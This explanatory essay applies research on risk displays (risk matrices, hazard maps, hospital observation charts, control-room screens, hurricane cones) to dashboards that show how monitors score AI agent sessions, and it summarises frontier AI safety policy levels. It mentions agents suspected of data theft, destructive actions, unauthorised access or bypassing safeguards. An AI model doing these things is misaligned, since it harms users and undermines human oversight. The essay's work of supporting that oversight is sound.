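A dashboard often shows where a single case falls on a scale, which is closer to a personal risk calculator than to a chart of an epidemic. *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19* (Freeman, Kerr and colleagues, 2021) used UK interviews and surveys to work out how to tell people their chance of dying if they caught the disease. Of the 29 people interviewed, 21 found a logarithmic scale confusing or unfair. One complained that it had "manipulated" a 12% risk to look higher.

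In one experiment, people who saw a 12% risk on a logarithmic scale rated it 40 out of 100 on average, not significantly higher than the 39 from people who saw it on a linear scale. Worry, trust and how well people felt they understood the information did not differ significantly either. The display also gave the risk as a number, so people may have relied on that instead of the scale. The risk did seem higher when it was written as "120 out of 1000" rather than "12%".

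Freeman and colleagues also tried adding comparison points to help people judge whether a number was large. On a logarithmic scale showing a 2% risk, marking the average risks for people aged 50, 70 and 85 slightly lowered the perceived risk. A graphic showing how risk was distributed across the population was harder to understand. A later survey of 2,500 people found no significant difference in any of the planned comparisons between five formats, some of which included comparison points.

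Describing the person had a much stronger effect. When the researchers deliberately mismatched numbers and people, participants rated a 0.1% risk for an 85-year-old man with a heart condition and diabetes as higher than a 20% risk for a healthy 30-year-old man. They sensibly drew on what they already knew about the disease, but that knowledge overrode the figure on the screen. On an AI dashboard, a label such as "trusted internal agent" might make a high score look harmless in the same way, although the researchers in these studies didn't test this.

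The researchers recommend a linear scale that stops at a realistic maximum, with a description of the kind of person who would be at that level. Most interviewees who discussed a shortened scale accepted it, but they wanted the display to make the cut obvious and explain it.

### Axes that leave out zero

Cutting off the bottom of a bar chart's scale puts the bars out of proportion to the values they show, whereas cutting off the unused top does not. *Truncating the Y-Axis* (Correll, Bertini and Franconeri, 2019) includes a Fox News chart of a tax rate rising by 4.6 percentage points. The second bar was six times as tall as the first, although the rate was only 1.13 times as high.

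Many guides forbid starting the axis above zero for bar charts but allow it for line charts, because a line shows values by position and slope rather than by length. To test that distinction, Correll and colleagues asked people to rate how large or how fast the changes in a series of bar and line charts looked. The axes started at zero or at one of two higher points. Changes looked bigger on the shortened axes with both types of chart. The effect persisted when the design openly marked the missing part, for example with a break in the axis, so people can apparently know that an axis is incomplete and still judge the change to be larger.

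Starting an axis at zero can also mislead readers. The magazine *National Review* once published a chart of global temperature whose axis began at 0 degrees Fahrenheit, which made decades of warming look like an almost level line. Correll and colleagues advise designers to decide which differences matter and to scale the axis so that those differences look as important as they are.

Suppose a monitor catches 96% of planted problems in one month and 98% in the next. On a bar chart, the two months look nearly identical if the axis starts at zero, but the second bar is three times as tall as the first if the axis starts at 95%. It is better to plot the share of problems the monitor missed, which fell from 4% to 2%. Those bars can start at zero and still show that the miss rate halved.

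Live dashboards can also mislead when software fits the axis to the latest data. A quiet day, with scores between 0.02 and 0.04, fills the chart with the same peaks as a day when scores reach 0.9. Fixing the axis range prevents this, and a separate close-up can show small movements to anyone who needs them.

### Breaks for a monitor's scores

The best place for a break on a score display is where the required action changes. Suppose nobody has to look at sessions that score below 0.50, someone reviews those from 0.50 to 0.80 by the next working day, and anything above 0.80 pages a responder. The main colour changes then belong at 0.50 and 0.80. The sessions at 0.19, 0.21 and 0.39 share a colour because the team treats them alike.

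The screen should also show the score, since 0.79 and 0.81 will have different colours. *Designing understandable, action-oriented, and well-perceived earthquake risk maps*, which tested 18 combinations of colours and legends on 593 people in Switzerland, provides some support for this. Legends that combined words with numbers helped people understand what the risk categories meant, and people preferred them to words alone, but these legends did not improve people's interpretation of the map as a whole. Only 41.8% of participants realised that no part of the country was free of earthquake risk, and the researchers advise calling the lowest class "very low risk" rather than "no risk". On a monitoring screen, "no review required" would be more accurate than "safe".

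Nobody seems to have compared breaks based on actions with breaks from a formula, and Schneider and colleagues say they found no such study. The rule also hides changes within a class, so an agent whose scores climb from 0.05 to 0.45 over a week would stay the same colour. One solution is to follow the German map, which uses several shades of yellow below the threshold and a clearer change of hue above it. A small line chart of each agent's recent scores would also show the climb.

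Different readers may need different class boundaries. The German threshold applies to ordinary buildings, and an engineer designing a dam has to follow stricter standards. A responder's screen should change colour at the score where the responder has to act, which may differ from the score where a manager has to act. If the team lowers the paging threshold from 0.80 to 0.70, the colour boundary has to move on the same day. Charts of earlier weeks should keep the old threshold. Otherwise, a session that scored 0.75 in March, when that was too low to page anyone, will look like an alert that somebody ignored.

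## What goes wrong when risk is shown as a few coloured levels or a matrix?

A risk matrix is a grid with likelihood on one axis and impact on the other. Its cells usually run from green, for unlikely and minor events, through amber to red, for likely and severe ones. Someone estimates an event's likelihood and impact, finds the cell where the two meet, and uses its colour to set the event's priority. The UK government uses a matrix in its National Risk Register, a list of the main dangers facing the country. The register's likelihood bands rise in fivefold steps, from less than 0.2% to more than 25%.

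A single-level rating omits the axes and shows only a word such as "low", "high" or "critical". Readers cannot tell from the word whether it came from a matrix, a monitor or a committee.

The classes in the last section grouped the values of one number into levels. A matrix does this for two numbers and then combines the levels, so it can rank two risks in the wrong order even when every estimate is correct.

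### The levels AI developers use

AI companies mostly use single levels, which they apply to a model's capabilities. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with published safety policies and identifies capability thresholds as a common element. A model that crosses a threshold needs stronger safeguards.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while a Critical one could open unprecedented routes. Models at High need adequate safeguards before release, and models at Critical also need them during development. OpenAI was already preparing another version in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

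OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, instead uses three numbered tiers for cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. Tier 3 for cyberattacks has almost the same definition as Critical, so the same model can be "Critical" in one document and "Tier 3" in another.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has Critical Capability Levels. In April 2026 the company added Tracked Capability Levels below them. Under *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, these trigger assessment and mitigation once a risk is significant but not yet critical. Google DeepMind and OpenAI define "critical" separately, so a chart that coloured both companies' critical models the same red would imply a comparison that neither company has made.

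Anthropic has moved away from AI Safety Levels, numbered sets of safeguards that future models would need. The July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* keeps the term for safeguards already in place, but calls a fixed list of controls for future models "overly rigid". Instead, it describes four capability thresholds and the safety argument a developer should be able to make at each. Anthropic had already concluded in 2025 that capability thresholds do not naturally fall into discrete levels.

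These ratings describe a model, not the severity of an alert. A model with no dangerous rating can still delete somebody's files, and one rated Critical for cybersecurity can spend all day fixing typing errors. An overseer could see "Critical" beside a model's name and "moderate" beside an alert about it, and both could be right, so the screen should show what each word is rating.

### Two risks that change places

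A three-by-three matrix is enough to show how a ranking goes wrong. In this example, likelihood and impact each run from 0 to 1, with breaks at one third and two thirds, and the colours follow a common pattern.

| Likelihood | Impact below 1/3 | Impact 1/3 to 2/3 | Impact above 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 2/3 | amber | red (risk A) | red |
| 1/3 to 2/3 | green | amber | red |
| Below 1/3 | green | green | amber (risk B) |

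The matrix colours risk A red and risk B amber, even though B has the higher expected loss. Expected loss is the average loss over many repetitions, calculated by multiplying likelihood by impact. A has a likelihood of 0.70 and an impact of 0.34, which gives an expected loss of 0.238. B has a likelihood of 0.32 and an impact of 0.99, which gives 0.317. If an impact of 1 means a loss of £1 million, A costs £238,000 on average and B about £317,000.

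The breaks between levels cause this. A's impact is only just above the lower break, but A shares a cell with risks that have an impact of 0.66. B's likelihood is only just below the lower break, but B shares a cell with risks that almost never happen.

A safety team may reasonably rank risks by something other than expected loss, giving more weight to one disaster than to many small losses that add up to the same amount. It would then put B even further ahead of A, so the matrix would be even less useful to that team. Where impact is only a word such as "moderate", nobody can multiply it by likelihood to check the colours.

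### Cox's conditions for the colours

The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox asked in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) whether better colouring could prevent such errors. He set out three conditions that a matrix should meet if its colours are to agree with the product of likelihood and impact:

- **Weak consistency:** every risk in a red cell is larger than every risk in a green cell.
- **Betweenness:** a risk whose likelihood and impact both rise slightly cannot jump from green to red without passing through an intermediate colour.
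- **Consistent colouring:** cells with similar risks get similar colours. A cell that reaches as high as the red cells, and never as low as the green ones, is red, and the reverse holds for green. Amber is for cells that overlap with both or lie between them.

The matrix above only just satisfies weak consistency, because the smallest product of likelihood and impact in a red cell equals the largest in a green cell. Both are 2/9, or about 0.222, at a corner where a red cell and a green cell meet. The matrix fails betweenness at the same corner. A risk with a likelihood of 0.33 and an impact of 0.66 is green, and one with 0.34 and 0.67 is red, although their products are close, at 0.218 and 0.228.

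A matrix must be much greener to meet all three conditions. No cell in the bottom row or the left column can be red, because each contains risks close to zero. The cells diagonally above them cannot be red either, because a risk could then cross a corner straight from green to red. Only the top-right cell can be red, and its smallest product is 4/9, or about 0.444. The largest product in B's cell is 0.333, so that cell has to be green. The range of products in A's cell overlaps with those of both red and green cells, so it becomes amber.

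A is now amber and B is green, and they are still in the wrong order. The conditions guarantee only that red risks are higher than green ones. They don't cover amber risks, and three of this matrix's cells are amber.

Cox also described range compression, in which very different risks get the same rating. A risk with a likelihood of 0.01 and an impact of 0.70 shares B's cell, although B is about 45 times as large. If risks were spread evenly over the grid, about 22% of random pairs would contain one red and one green risk with the common colours, and 12% with the stricter ones. For all other pairs, a reader cannot tell from the colours alone which risk is larger. Cox estimated that typical matrices show correctly and unambiguously which risk is larger for fewer than 10% of random pairs.

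A risk matrix misleads most when common events are mild and rare ones severe. Suppose a two-by-two matrix splits each axis at 0.5, and every risk's likelihood and impact add up to 0.75. A risk with a likelihood of 0.65 and an impact of 0.10 is rated "medium" because one value is above 0.5, although likelihood times impact is only 0.065. A risk at 0.375 on both axes is rated "low", although its product is 0.141. Every medium risk in this set has a smaller product than every low one. Cox called matrices "worse than useless" in such cases, because a manager would do better choosing at random.

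AI monitoring may well produce risks of roughly this kind, since OpenAI's March figures show moderate alerts but no real cases at the highest level. A matrix of AI incidents wouldn't necessarily rank them backwards, because the result depends on the exact numbers, but a team should check its own past incidents before relying on a matrix.

### Labels that hide the size of a step

Many matrices number their rows and columns from 1 to 5, and people often multiply the two numbers to get a score. This is misleading when each step stands for a fivefold increase in likelihood or impact. A risk in likelihood row 1 and impact column 5 is then as serious as one in row 2 and column 4, or one in row 3 and column 3. But their scores are 5, 8 and 9, so the last seems almost twice as serious as the first. If the levels are labelled 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 instead, all three risks score 625 (1 × 625, 5 × 125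 and 25 × 25).

*How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two randomised online experiments that tested whether such labels help ordinary readers. The 2,699 participants, all in the UK, saw invented flood risks called A and B. Eight basic questions asked them to read information from the display, such as the likelihood of risk A. Another 18 asked them to compare risks, for example by deciding which of two flood schemes had reduced likelihood the most. To get these comparisons right, participants had to understand that the steps were unequal.

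The first experiment assigned 1,426 people to one of four displays: a standard matrix with rectangular cells, a matrix with square cells, a "logarithmic" matrix whose cells grew larger towards the top right as a reminder that the steps get bigger, or a short paragraph of text. On the basic questions, all four groups averaged between 6.5 and 6.8 out of 8. On the comparisons, the logarithmic group averaged 7.75 out of 18 and the text group 7.21, a statistically significant difference of about half a question. Neither of the other matrix groups did significantly better than the text group.

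The second experiment, with 1,273 people, dropped the square cells. It also varied whether the labels ran from 1 to 5 or from 1 to 625, and whether the explanation of each level appeared in a separate legend or in the display itself. Everyone learned that each level was five times the previous one. The table gives the average number of correct comparisons out of 18.

| Labels | Explanation of levels | Standard matrix | Logarithmic matrix | Text |
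|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | Separate legend | 7.60 | 7.40 | 7.23 |
| 1 to 5 | In the display | 7.84 | 8.36 | 7.09 |
| 1 to 625 | Separate legend | 10.32 | 10.10 | 10.91 |
| 1 to 625 | In the display | 10.86 | 11.05 | 9.19 |

The labels mattered far more than the shape of the cells. People who saw the geometric labels scored 10.39 on average, compared with 7.61 for those who saw labels from 1 to 5. People could read the answers to some questions, about how many times more likely one risk was than another, almost directly from the geometric labels, but the advantage remained when Sutherland and colleagues left those questions out. People who saw the geometric labels did slightly worse on the basic questions, perhaps because the labels were unfamiliar.

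Text did as well as a matrix in several conditions. With geometric labels and a separate legend, text scored highest of the three formats, though only by a fraction of a question. It did worse when the explanations were part of the paragraph, which made the sentences long and dense. On the basic and comparison questions combined, both matrices scored higher than text overall, but they did not differ significantly from each other.

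Each display contained only one or two risks, so we can't conclude much from these results about a matrix with thirty. A matrix may be much more useful at that size, because thirty paragraphs are hard to compare. For a single alert, though, a sentence that gives the likelihood and impact may work just as well.

Even the best group got about seven of the 18 comparisons wrong. The participants were members of the public, and most had no experience with risk matrices. Those with experience did comparatively well with the standard design, so a team that already uses one may need practice before it benefits from a new format. Participants who used the geometric labels were about as likely to prefer them as to prefer the ordinary ones.

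The experiments did not test the colours of the cells or whether people would take green to mean "safe", a mistake that blue encouraged on the volcano maps. Geometric labels would also be a poor choice for a monitor's severity levels, which give only an order. Numbering four levels 1, 5, 25 and 125 would imply that the top one is 125 times as serious as the bottom one. Sutherland and colleagues acknowledge that precise-looking numbers can make a rough assessment seem exact, but they consider vague words the greater danger.

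### When a level is the right thing to show

The best argument for levels is that they can commit people to an action in advance. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that a coming model, Astra, had reached Critical, a conclusion it had drawn the night before. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and extended monitoring to all agentic uses of the model, including in training and evaluation. A more precise score would not obviously have helped, because OpenAI had to decide whether to tighten security, and the level was enough to decide that.

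On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported that further tests had led the company to believe the model met the Critical threshold. A dashboard that showed only a red "Critical" would have looked the same before and after those tests. The precautions might rightly be the same too, since OpenAI's policy is to err on the side of caution, but the evidence had changed. The labels "Critical: not ruled out" and "Critical: confirmed" could have triggered the same precautions while showing the overseer how much was known.

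A screen that shows "below threshold" in reassuring green can hide a close call, and this will probably matter more as models improve. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and depended on more subjective judgement than it would like.

Levels also give people a shared vocabulary, provided someone has written down what the words mean. Sutherland and colleagues cite intelligence analysts who took "serious possibility" to mean anything from a 20% to an 80% chance. Written definitions can still change. Anthropic's AI Safety Levels originally referred to both models and safeguards, but from October 2024 they referred only to safeguards, so an old chart that labels a model "ASL-2" uses the term in a sense the company has dropped. A dashboard can link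 each label to the version of the policy that defined it.

The remaining advantage of levels is that a responder who has just woken up can take in one word faster than two estimates and their product. If the screen shows only one alert, that word may be all they need at first. If it shows five alerts, all "high", the word doesn't help them choose which to open first. The screen then needs to order the alerts within that level, using the underlying estimates if they are good enough.

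Doing arithmetic with levels can also mislead. If a manager codes low, medium and high as 1, 2 and 3, one low and one high incident have the same average as two medium ones. The two pairs may not be equally bad, and the levels don't contain enough information to tell. For a monthly report, it is safer to count the incidents at each level and describe the worst ones.

A team that wants to keep a matrix can print the estimated likelihood and impact beside each risk and sort the list by expected loss. It can also plot the risks on two logarithmic axes, where risks with the same expected loss lie on a straight diagonal line. A and B would then be on the correct sides of such a line, and the reader could see that they are quite close together. Both methods work only if the team has numbers it trusts. If it has only a committee's view that a risk is "unlikely" and "severe", those words and the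 reasons for them are more informative than the colour of the cell.

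## How does the arrangement of a display direct attention?

A good score in a well-chosen colour doesn't help if the overseer doesn't look at it. The layout of a screen affects what people look at first, how far their eyes have to move to make sense of it, and how much they have to remember while reading it.

### From seeing a display to acting on it

Lindell (2020), in *Improving Hazard Map Comprehension for Protective Action Decision Making*, reviews research on how people read maps of wildfires, tornadoes, hurricanes and other dangers. Drawing on the psychologist Mary Hegarty, Lindell divides map reading into four steps. Readers have to see the symbols clearly, pay attention to the ones that matter, build a mental picture of how they fit together, and draw conclusions from that picture. Within these steps, each time readers look up a value, they find the place, match its colour to the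 legend, remember the value, and compare it with another value or a limit.

Many people cannot use a hazard map because they cannot find their own home on it. Lindell reports that hazard zones are easier to interpret when their borders follow rivers or roads than when they follow height contours, and that some authorities define hurricane evacuation zones by postal code because people recognise those even more easily. An AI dashboard that identifies a session only by a long string of characters creates a similar problem. Showing the task name and the employee who started it would help an overseer find the right session.

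Attention depends on what stands out and on what the reader expects or wants to know. Pauly and Schwan (2025), in *Dynamic data visualizations as events*, asked people to watch animated maps of invented insect populations and press a key whenever one meaningful event ended and another began. People agreed more on when this happened if the trend matched the species' description as endangered or invasive, but only when the colour scale made the direction of change easy to see. A follow-up that varied the spatial pattern instead of the colours only partly repeated this result. Telling overseers what to watch for may therefore help little if the change is hard to see.

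Readers can also misread a display when it leaves something out. US forecasters outline the area of a tornado warning on a map. The danger is greatest at the edge nearest the storm, but people who see only the outline tend to think the centre is most dangerous. Adding a radar image of the storm reduces this error but doesn't eliminate it. Similarly, if an AI dashboard shades a ten-minute stretch of a session as suspicious, overseers might start in the middle, even if the crucial command came in the first few seconds. Marking the command itself would save them from guessing where to look.

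The last step, drawing a conclusion, can fail even when the others succeed. In one experiment that Lindell describes, people played a county emergency manager tracking four hurricanes. They judged reasonably well where each storm might strike, but recommended too few evacuations. The maps showed where people were in danger but not when to act. Lindell suggests drawing an arc as far from the coast as the storm will travel in the time an evacuation takes. If the storm moves at 20 km/h and the evacuation takes 30 hours, the arc would be 600 km from the coast. The evacuation would start when the storm's damaging winds reached the arc.

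Lindell also found that studies comparing tornado displays contradict one another, and concluded that the design of these displays has either very small or very complex effects. The evidence from hospitals is much clearer, but a volcano study is the best place to start because it recorded where people looked.

### One merged zone or several separate hazards

An erupting volcano can drop ash over a wide area, throw rocks a few kilometres and send mudflows down river valleys. A map can outline each hazard separately, or merge them into zones of high, medium and low hazard. *Volcanic hazard map visualisation affects cognition and crisis decision-making* (Clive, Lindsay and colleagues, 2021) compared the two styles in a study of 81 people near Mount Taranaki in New Zealand.

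*Building a Better Hazard Map*, a project report by Lindsay, Thompson and colleagues, describes how the researchers recruited residents and visitors in libraries and a museum and tracked their eye movements as they looked at maps on a screen. Everyone worked through five maps of an imaginary eruption and answered questions about marked places. One map offered three routes to the airport: a short one through a valley with a high lahar hazard, a medium one through light ashfall, and a long one that avoided every hazard. The researchers randomly assigned people to four groups. Once the eruption had begun, three groups, totaling 60 people, saw separate outlines, and the other 21 people saw merged zones.

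People who saw the merged zones perceived a greater threat, paid less attention to the map and made more cautious decisions under pressure. Those who saw separate outlines looked at the legend more often. People who already believed an eruption would be very serious also spent less time on the map, whichever version they saw.

It is hard to tell from these eye-tracking results which group read the map better, because they show where people looked but not what they learned. People may have looked less at the merged map because it was easier to understand, or because they stopped once they saw that a place was in a high zone. More visits to the legend could mean that people were reading carefully or that the map was hard to decode.

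People who respond more cautiously to a display haven't necessarily read it better. A driver who takes the longest route to the airport avoids the ash, but may arrive too late to leave. Whether the longest route is a good choice depends on how dangerous light ash is to drivers and how much the delay matters. In Matzen's wildfire game, darker colours led some people to leave when they should have stayed. A display improves decisions only if it makes people more careful where the danger justifies it, without making them equally careful everywhere else.

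The type of hazard also matters, because people should usually stay indoors during ashfall but need to get out of a valley before a lahar arrives. If a map merges both hazards into one "high" zone, people there might believe they are in danger without knowing whether to stay indoors or leave.

Clive and colleagues suggest using merged zones early in a crisis to catch people's attention, and separate outlines later, when decisions depend on the details. This seems sensible, but the experiment compared the two styles only on maps of an eruption already under way. Nobody tested whether merged zones work better before an eruption starts, or whether people cope well with a change of style during a crisis.

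### Hospital charts

Nurses record a patient's pulse, blood pressure, temperature and other vital signs on an observation chart, and are supposed to notice when a reading becomes abnormal. Using these charts is more like an AI overseer's work than reading a volcano map is, because trained staff use the same display every day and often have little time.

*Detecting abnormal vital signs on six observation charts* (Horswill, Preece and colleagues, 2010) tested four charts from Australian hospitals and two versions of a new one. The team had first reviewed 25 existing charts and found 1,189 usability problems. On the new chart, the most important signs were at the top and each had its own graph. Coloured bands grew darker as readings became more abnormal. The colour key, the emergency criteria and the actions staff should take were all on the same page as the data, so nobody had to remember a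 reading while turning the page. A bold line after every third column helped people stay in the right column.

The participants were 45 doctors and nurses, and 44 people new to such charts. They memorised the normal range for each sign, then looked at 48 sets of real patient data, each covering 13 points in time. Half the sets contained one abnormal reading. The error rate was 9.8% on the better version of the new chart, about 24% on two existing charts with coloured bands, and 32.6% on a chart that showed every reading as a written number. Guessing would have given an error rate of about 50%.

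Response times followed nearly the same order, with people fastest on the new charts and slowest on the table of numbers. The professionals were quicker than the novices on the two charts without coloured bands, but no more accurate overall. Their experience did not make up for a poor layout, even in a quiet room with no other tasks. Preece, Hill and colleagues (2012) later published the experiment in a medical journal as *Supporting the detection of patient deterioration*.

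The charts differed in so many ways that this experiment cannot show which features mattered. Christofidis (2015) therefore tested some features separately in *Resolving contentious hospital observation chart design decisions using a behavioural experimental approach*. The thesis also explains why a table of numbers is demanding. To relate a patient's pulse to their blood pressure, a novice has to find the pulse, recall its normal range, compare the two, and remember the result while doing the same for blood pressure. With coloured bands, the novice can see whether each value is normal without making that comparison.

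Some hospitals plotted pulse and blood pressure on the same graph, partly because staff valued a pattern they called the Seagull Sign, which appears when the pulse rises above the upper blood pressure reading. Christofidis compared shared and separate graphs with 41 nurses who had learned to look for the sign and 113 novices, some of whom had also learned it. People were faster and made fewer errors with separate graphs, and did best when those graphs also had coloured bands. The shared graph gave no advantage even when the analysis included only people who knew the sign and patients who could show it.

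Familiarity with a chart did not make up for poor design. Christofidis tested 101 doctors and nurses who regularly used one of two older designs. Those who used a chart with coloured bands made about 1.6 times as many errors on it as on the best new chart. Those who used a chart without bands made 5.4 times as many, although the test version differed slightly from their own. A team that keeps a poor dashboard because everyone knows it may likewise make more errors than it would with a better one.

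Nurses using the new chart had to convert each reading into points and add them up, and its designers had included a row for writing down the points for each sign. People were less accurate when they had to fill in these rows. Christofidis had expected more errors without the rows, because people would have to keep a running total in their heads. Good design principles supported both options, so only an experiment could settle which was better.

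One hospital that introduced a version of the chart recorded 45% fewer cardiac arrests afterwards. This was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes at the hospital may have contributed to the drop.

### Counting what is fixed or what is left

A safety dashboard can report the same situation as 28 hazards corrected or as 12 uncorrected. In *The Influence of Presentation Frames of Visualization Information for Safety*, Yuan, Yan and colleagues (2023) compared these two framings with 166 students at a university in Xi'an, China. The students looked at charts of hazards in five areas and answered ten questions, such as which area had the most hazards and how safe the whole district was.

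Each student used one of three screens. The simplest showed counts of hazards, the second added the percentage corrected or uncorrected, and the third also added gauges of the risk of an accident. The table gives the average accuracy score out of 100 when the screen showed only corrected or only uncorrected hazards.

| Screen | Corrected hazards, in green | Uncorrected hazards, in red |
|---|---|---|
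| Counts | 78.0 | 64.7 |
| Counts and percentages | 78.8 | 68.7 |
| Counts, percentages and risk gauges | 90.7 | 78.8 |

Students also judged the district safer when the screen showed corrected hazards. This difference was significant on the two fuller screens but not on the one that showed only counts.

Four of the questions asked about the number or percentage of hazards *corrected*. Students who saw that figure could read off the answer, while those who saw uncorrected hazards had to work it out. Questions about the remaining work might well have favoured the other version, so the results don't justify dashboards that report only good news. The researchers also acknowledge that the colours changed along with the wording, so green and red may have caused some of the difference in perceived danger.

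The third screen's high scores have a similar explanation, because three of the questions were about the likelihood of accidents and only that screen showed it. The extra panels did not significantly reduce accuracy on the basic questions about counts, which suggests that adding relevant information is not always harmful.

Yuan and colleagues recommend combining the two ways of presenting hazards. If an AI dashboard showed "12 of 40 alerts still open", an overseer could see how much work is left and that the team has closed the other 28. "28 alerts closed" on its own would not show whether 12 alerts or 1,200 were still waiting.

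### Grey screens in control rooms

Designers of control rooms have to make one abnormal reading stand out among hundreds of normal ones. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission reviews screens and controls in nuclear power stations using its NUREG-0700 guidelines, which advise designers to use few colours, give each a single meaning, and back it up with another cue such as a shape or a word. ISA-101, the International Society of Automation's standard for screens in refineries, chemical works and similar plants, favours neutral backgrounds such as light grey and reserves alarm colours for alarms.

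On many older screens, running pumps were bright green and full tanks bright blue, so equipment that was working normally drew attention away from a red alarm. On a grey screen, the alarm may be the only strong colour. But a grey screen doesn't prevent a flood of alarms, and if fifty things turn red at once, none of them stands out.

ISA-101 also describes a hierarchy of screens. The first gives an overview of everything the operator is responsible for, and the next shows one part of the plant with the controls for routine work. Further screens show individual equipment in detail and help with diagnosis. An operator can notice a problem on the overview and then open more detailed screens to find its cause, without having to keep every valve in view.

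These documents are based on research, older standards and professional judgement. The nuclear regulator also expects designers to test a new control room with trained crews in a simulator. In an often-cited simulator study for the Abnormal Situation Management Consortium, a group of companies that run or equip industrial plants, operators dealt with problems about 40% faster using displays designed on similar principles. The new displays changed several things at once, including layout, colour and the use of graphs, so the study supports the approach as a whole but doesn't show how much the grey background contributed.

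Engineers usually know the normal pressure in a refinery pipe and can draw its limits on the screen, but an AI agent may do something new in every session. Greying out unflagged sessions could therefore hide a problem that the monitor missed. A team could reduce this risk by having overseers open a few grey sessions at random each day.

### Arranging an AI safety screen

Combining several risk scores into one index is like merging hazard zones. For example, a monitor might give each session four scores, and the dashboard might show their average.

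| Session | Data theft | Destructive action | Unauthorised access | Bypassing safeguards | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The two sessions look identical on the dashboard, although A shows strong signs of data theft and B shows weak signs of everything. Displaying the highest score would distinguish them, but an overseer who saw only "0.90" still wouldn't know whether to protect a database or stop an agent from deleting files.

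The new hospital chart addresses this problem by triggering an emergency call when any single reading is in the most extreme band, and by using a total score to catch patients who are slightly unwell in several ways. An AI dashboard could likewise page someone when any one score is very high, and use a combined index to find sessions like B. However, the hospital's points put different vital signs on a common scale. Adding a monitor's scores makes sense only if a team has checked that 0.30 for data theft and 0.30 for destructive action mean roughly the same thing.

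The index could then set the order of the queue, and the separate scores could appear when an overseer opens a session. This follows the volcano researchers' advice to give a general impression first and then the details needed for the decision, although nobody has tested it on AI overseers. The queue should probably also show the name of the highest-scoring category, because it takes up little space and may determine who needs to respond.

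A score also belongs next to the information that explains it. Showing "Data theft: 0.90 (pages at 0.80)" saves the reader from having to remember the score while searching a help page for the threshold. The monitor's reasons should likewise appear next to links to their evidence. For example, a link beside the claim that an agent copied customer records should open the exact command, so the overseer doesn't have to scroll through thousands of lines and risk judging the wrong one.

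When an alert requires a decision, the top of the screen should show what the agent is suspected of doing, whether it is still running, how much time remains, and what happens if nobody clears the alert. The time limit serves the same purpose as Lindell's evacuation arc. If a responder has 30 minutes and needs 10 to pause the agent safely, only 20 are left to investigate, and the screen can count down those 20 minutes.

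In the Taranaki study, people who had a task to complete spent more time on the part of the display headed "What to do", while those who were simply looking spent more on the map and legend. A large "Pause agent" instruction near the top of a dashboard might therefore draw responders away from the evidence they need to judge whether an alert is false. Clive and colleagues found that giving people simple tasks to carry out with a map may encourage them to read it. A dashboard could do this by prompting the responder to open the suspicious command and confirm whether the user had authorised it. This would direct them to the evidence and record what they checked.

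## How can a display show uncertainty without being misread?

An overseer can look at the right number on a screen and still misjudge how certain it is. People often treat a line that marks a level of probability as the edge of the danger, so they feel safe just outside it. They also often mistake a picture of a forecast's uncertainty for a picture of the danger's size or strength. The cone that US forecasters draw for hurricanes causes both errors, and several groups of researchers have tested alternatives.

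### What the hurricane cone represents

The National Hurricane Center's forecast cone starts at the storm and widens along its expected path. According to the agency's *Definition of the NHC Track Forecast Cone*, forecasters centre a circle on the storm's predicted position for each forecast time. They choose the radius so that two-thirds of their errors over the previous five years fall inside the circle. The cone is the area that the circles sweep out. For Atlantic storms in 2026, the radius is 39 nautical miles (72 km) one day ahead and 200 nautical miles (370 km) five days ahead.

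A storm's forecast cone shows where its centre will probably go. The cone is drawn from circles sized by the errors in past forecasts, so a small storm gets the same circles as a huge one. At each forecast time, the centre has about a one-in-three chance of being outside the circle, and wind and flooding can reach far beyond the centre.

The storm's centre has a two-thirds chance of being somewhere in the circle, but the chance that it will pass over a particular town is usually much lower. Even specialists can confuse the two. *Effects of ensemble and summary displays on interpretations of geospatial uncertainty data* (Padilla, Ruginski and Creem-Regehr, 2017) describes places inside the cone as having a 66% likelihood of being struck by the storm's centre.

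### How people misread the cone

Evans, Broad and colleagues (2021), in *An Interdisciplinary Approach to Evaluate Public Comprehension of the “Cone of Uncertainty”*, asked 2,847 Florida residents true-or-false questions about the cone. Of these residents, 48% believed that forecasters predicted no damage outside the cone, and 44% thought the graphic gave the storm's size. At the time, the cone had a dotted area for the last two days of the forecast, and 58% thought this area showed the storm at its largest.

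Someone who guesses on true-or-false questions gets about half of them wrong, so the figures near 50% may include many people with no firm view. But an error rate of 58% is worse than guessing, which suggests that the dots misled people.

The cone's edge also affects decisions, even though neighbouring towns on either side of it face nearly the same danger. In experiments by the psychologist Jessica Witt, people saw hurricane forecasts and decided whether to evacuate a town. According to CNN (2021), they evacuated most towns inside the cone and few outside it, and the rate fell steeply almost exactly at the edge.

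### Drawing possible tracks instead

Forecasters can also draw a set of possible tracks, called an ensemble, with no boundary around them. The storm is more likely to pass where the tracks are close together. An ensemble can show that a storm will probably pass either left or right of an island, whereas a cone would cover the island too.

In 2016, Ruginski and colleagues compared three versions of the cone with two other displays, a single track and an ensemble. Participants rated the expected damage to an oil platform from 1 (none) to 7 (severe). Padilla and colleagues report that people who saw a cone expected more damage at the centre of the forecast when the storm would arrive later, while people who saw an ensemble expected less. Cone viewers were also more likely to say that the storm was growing.

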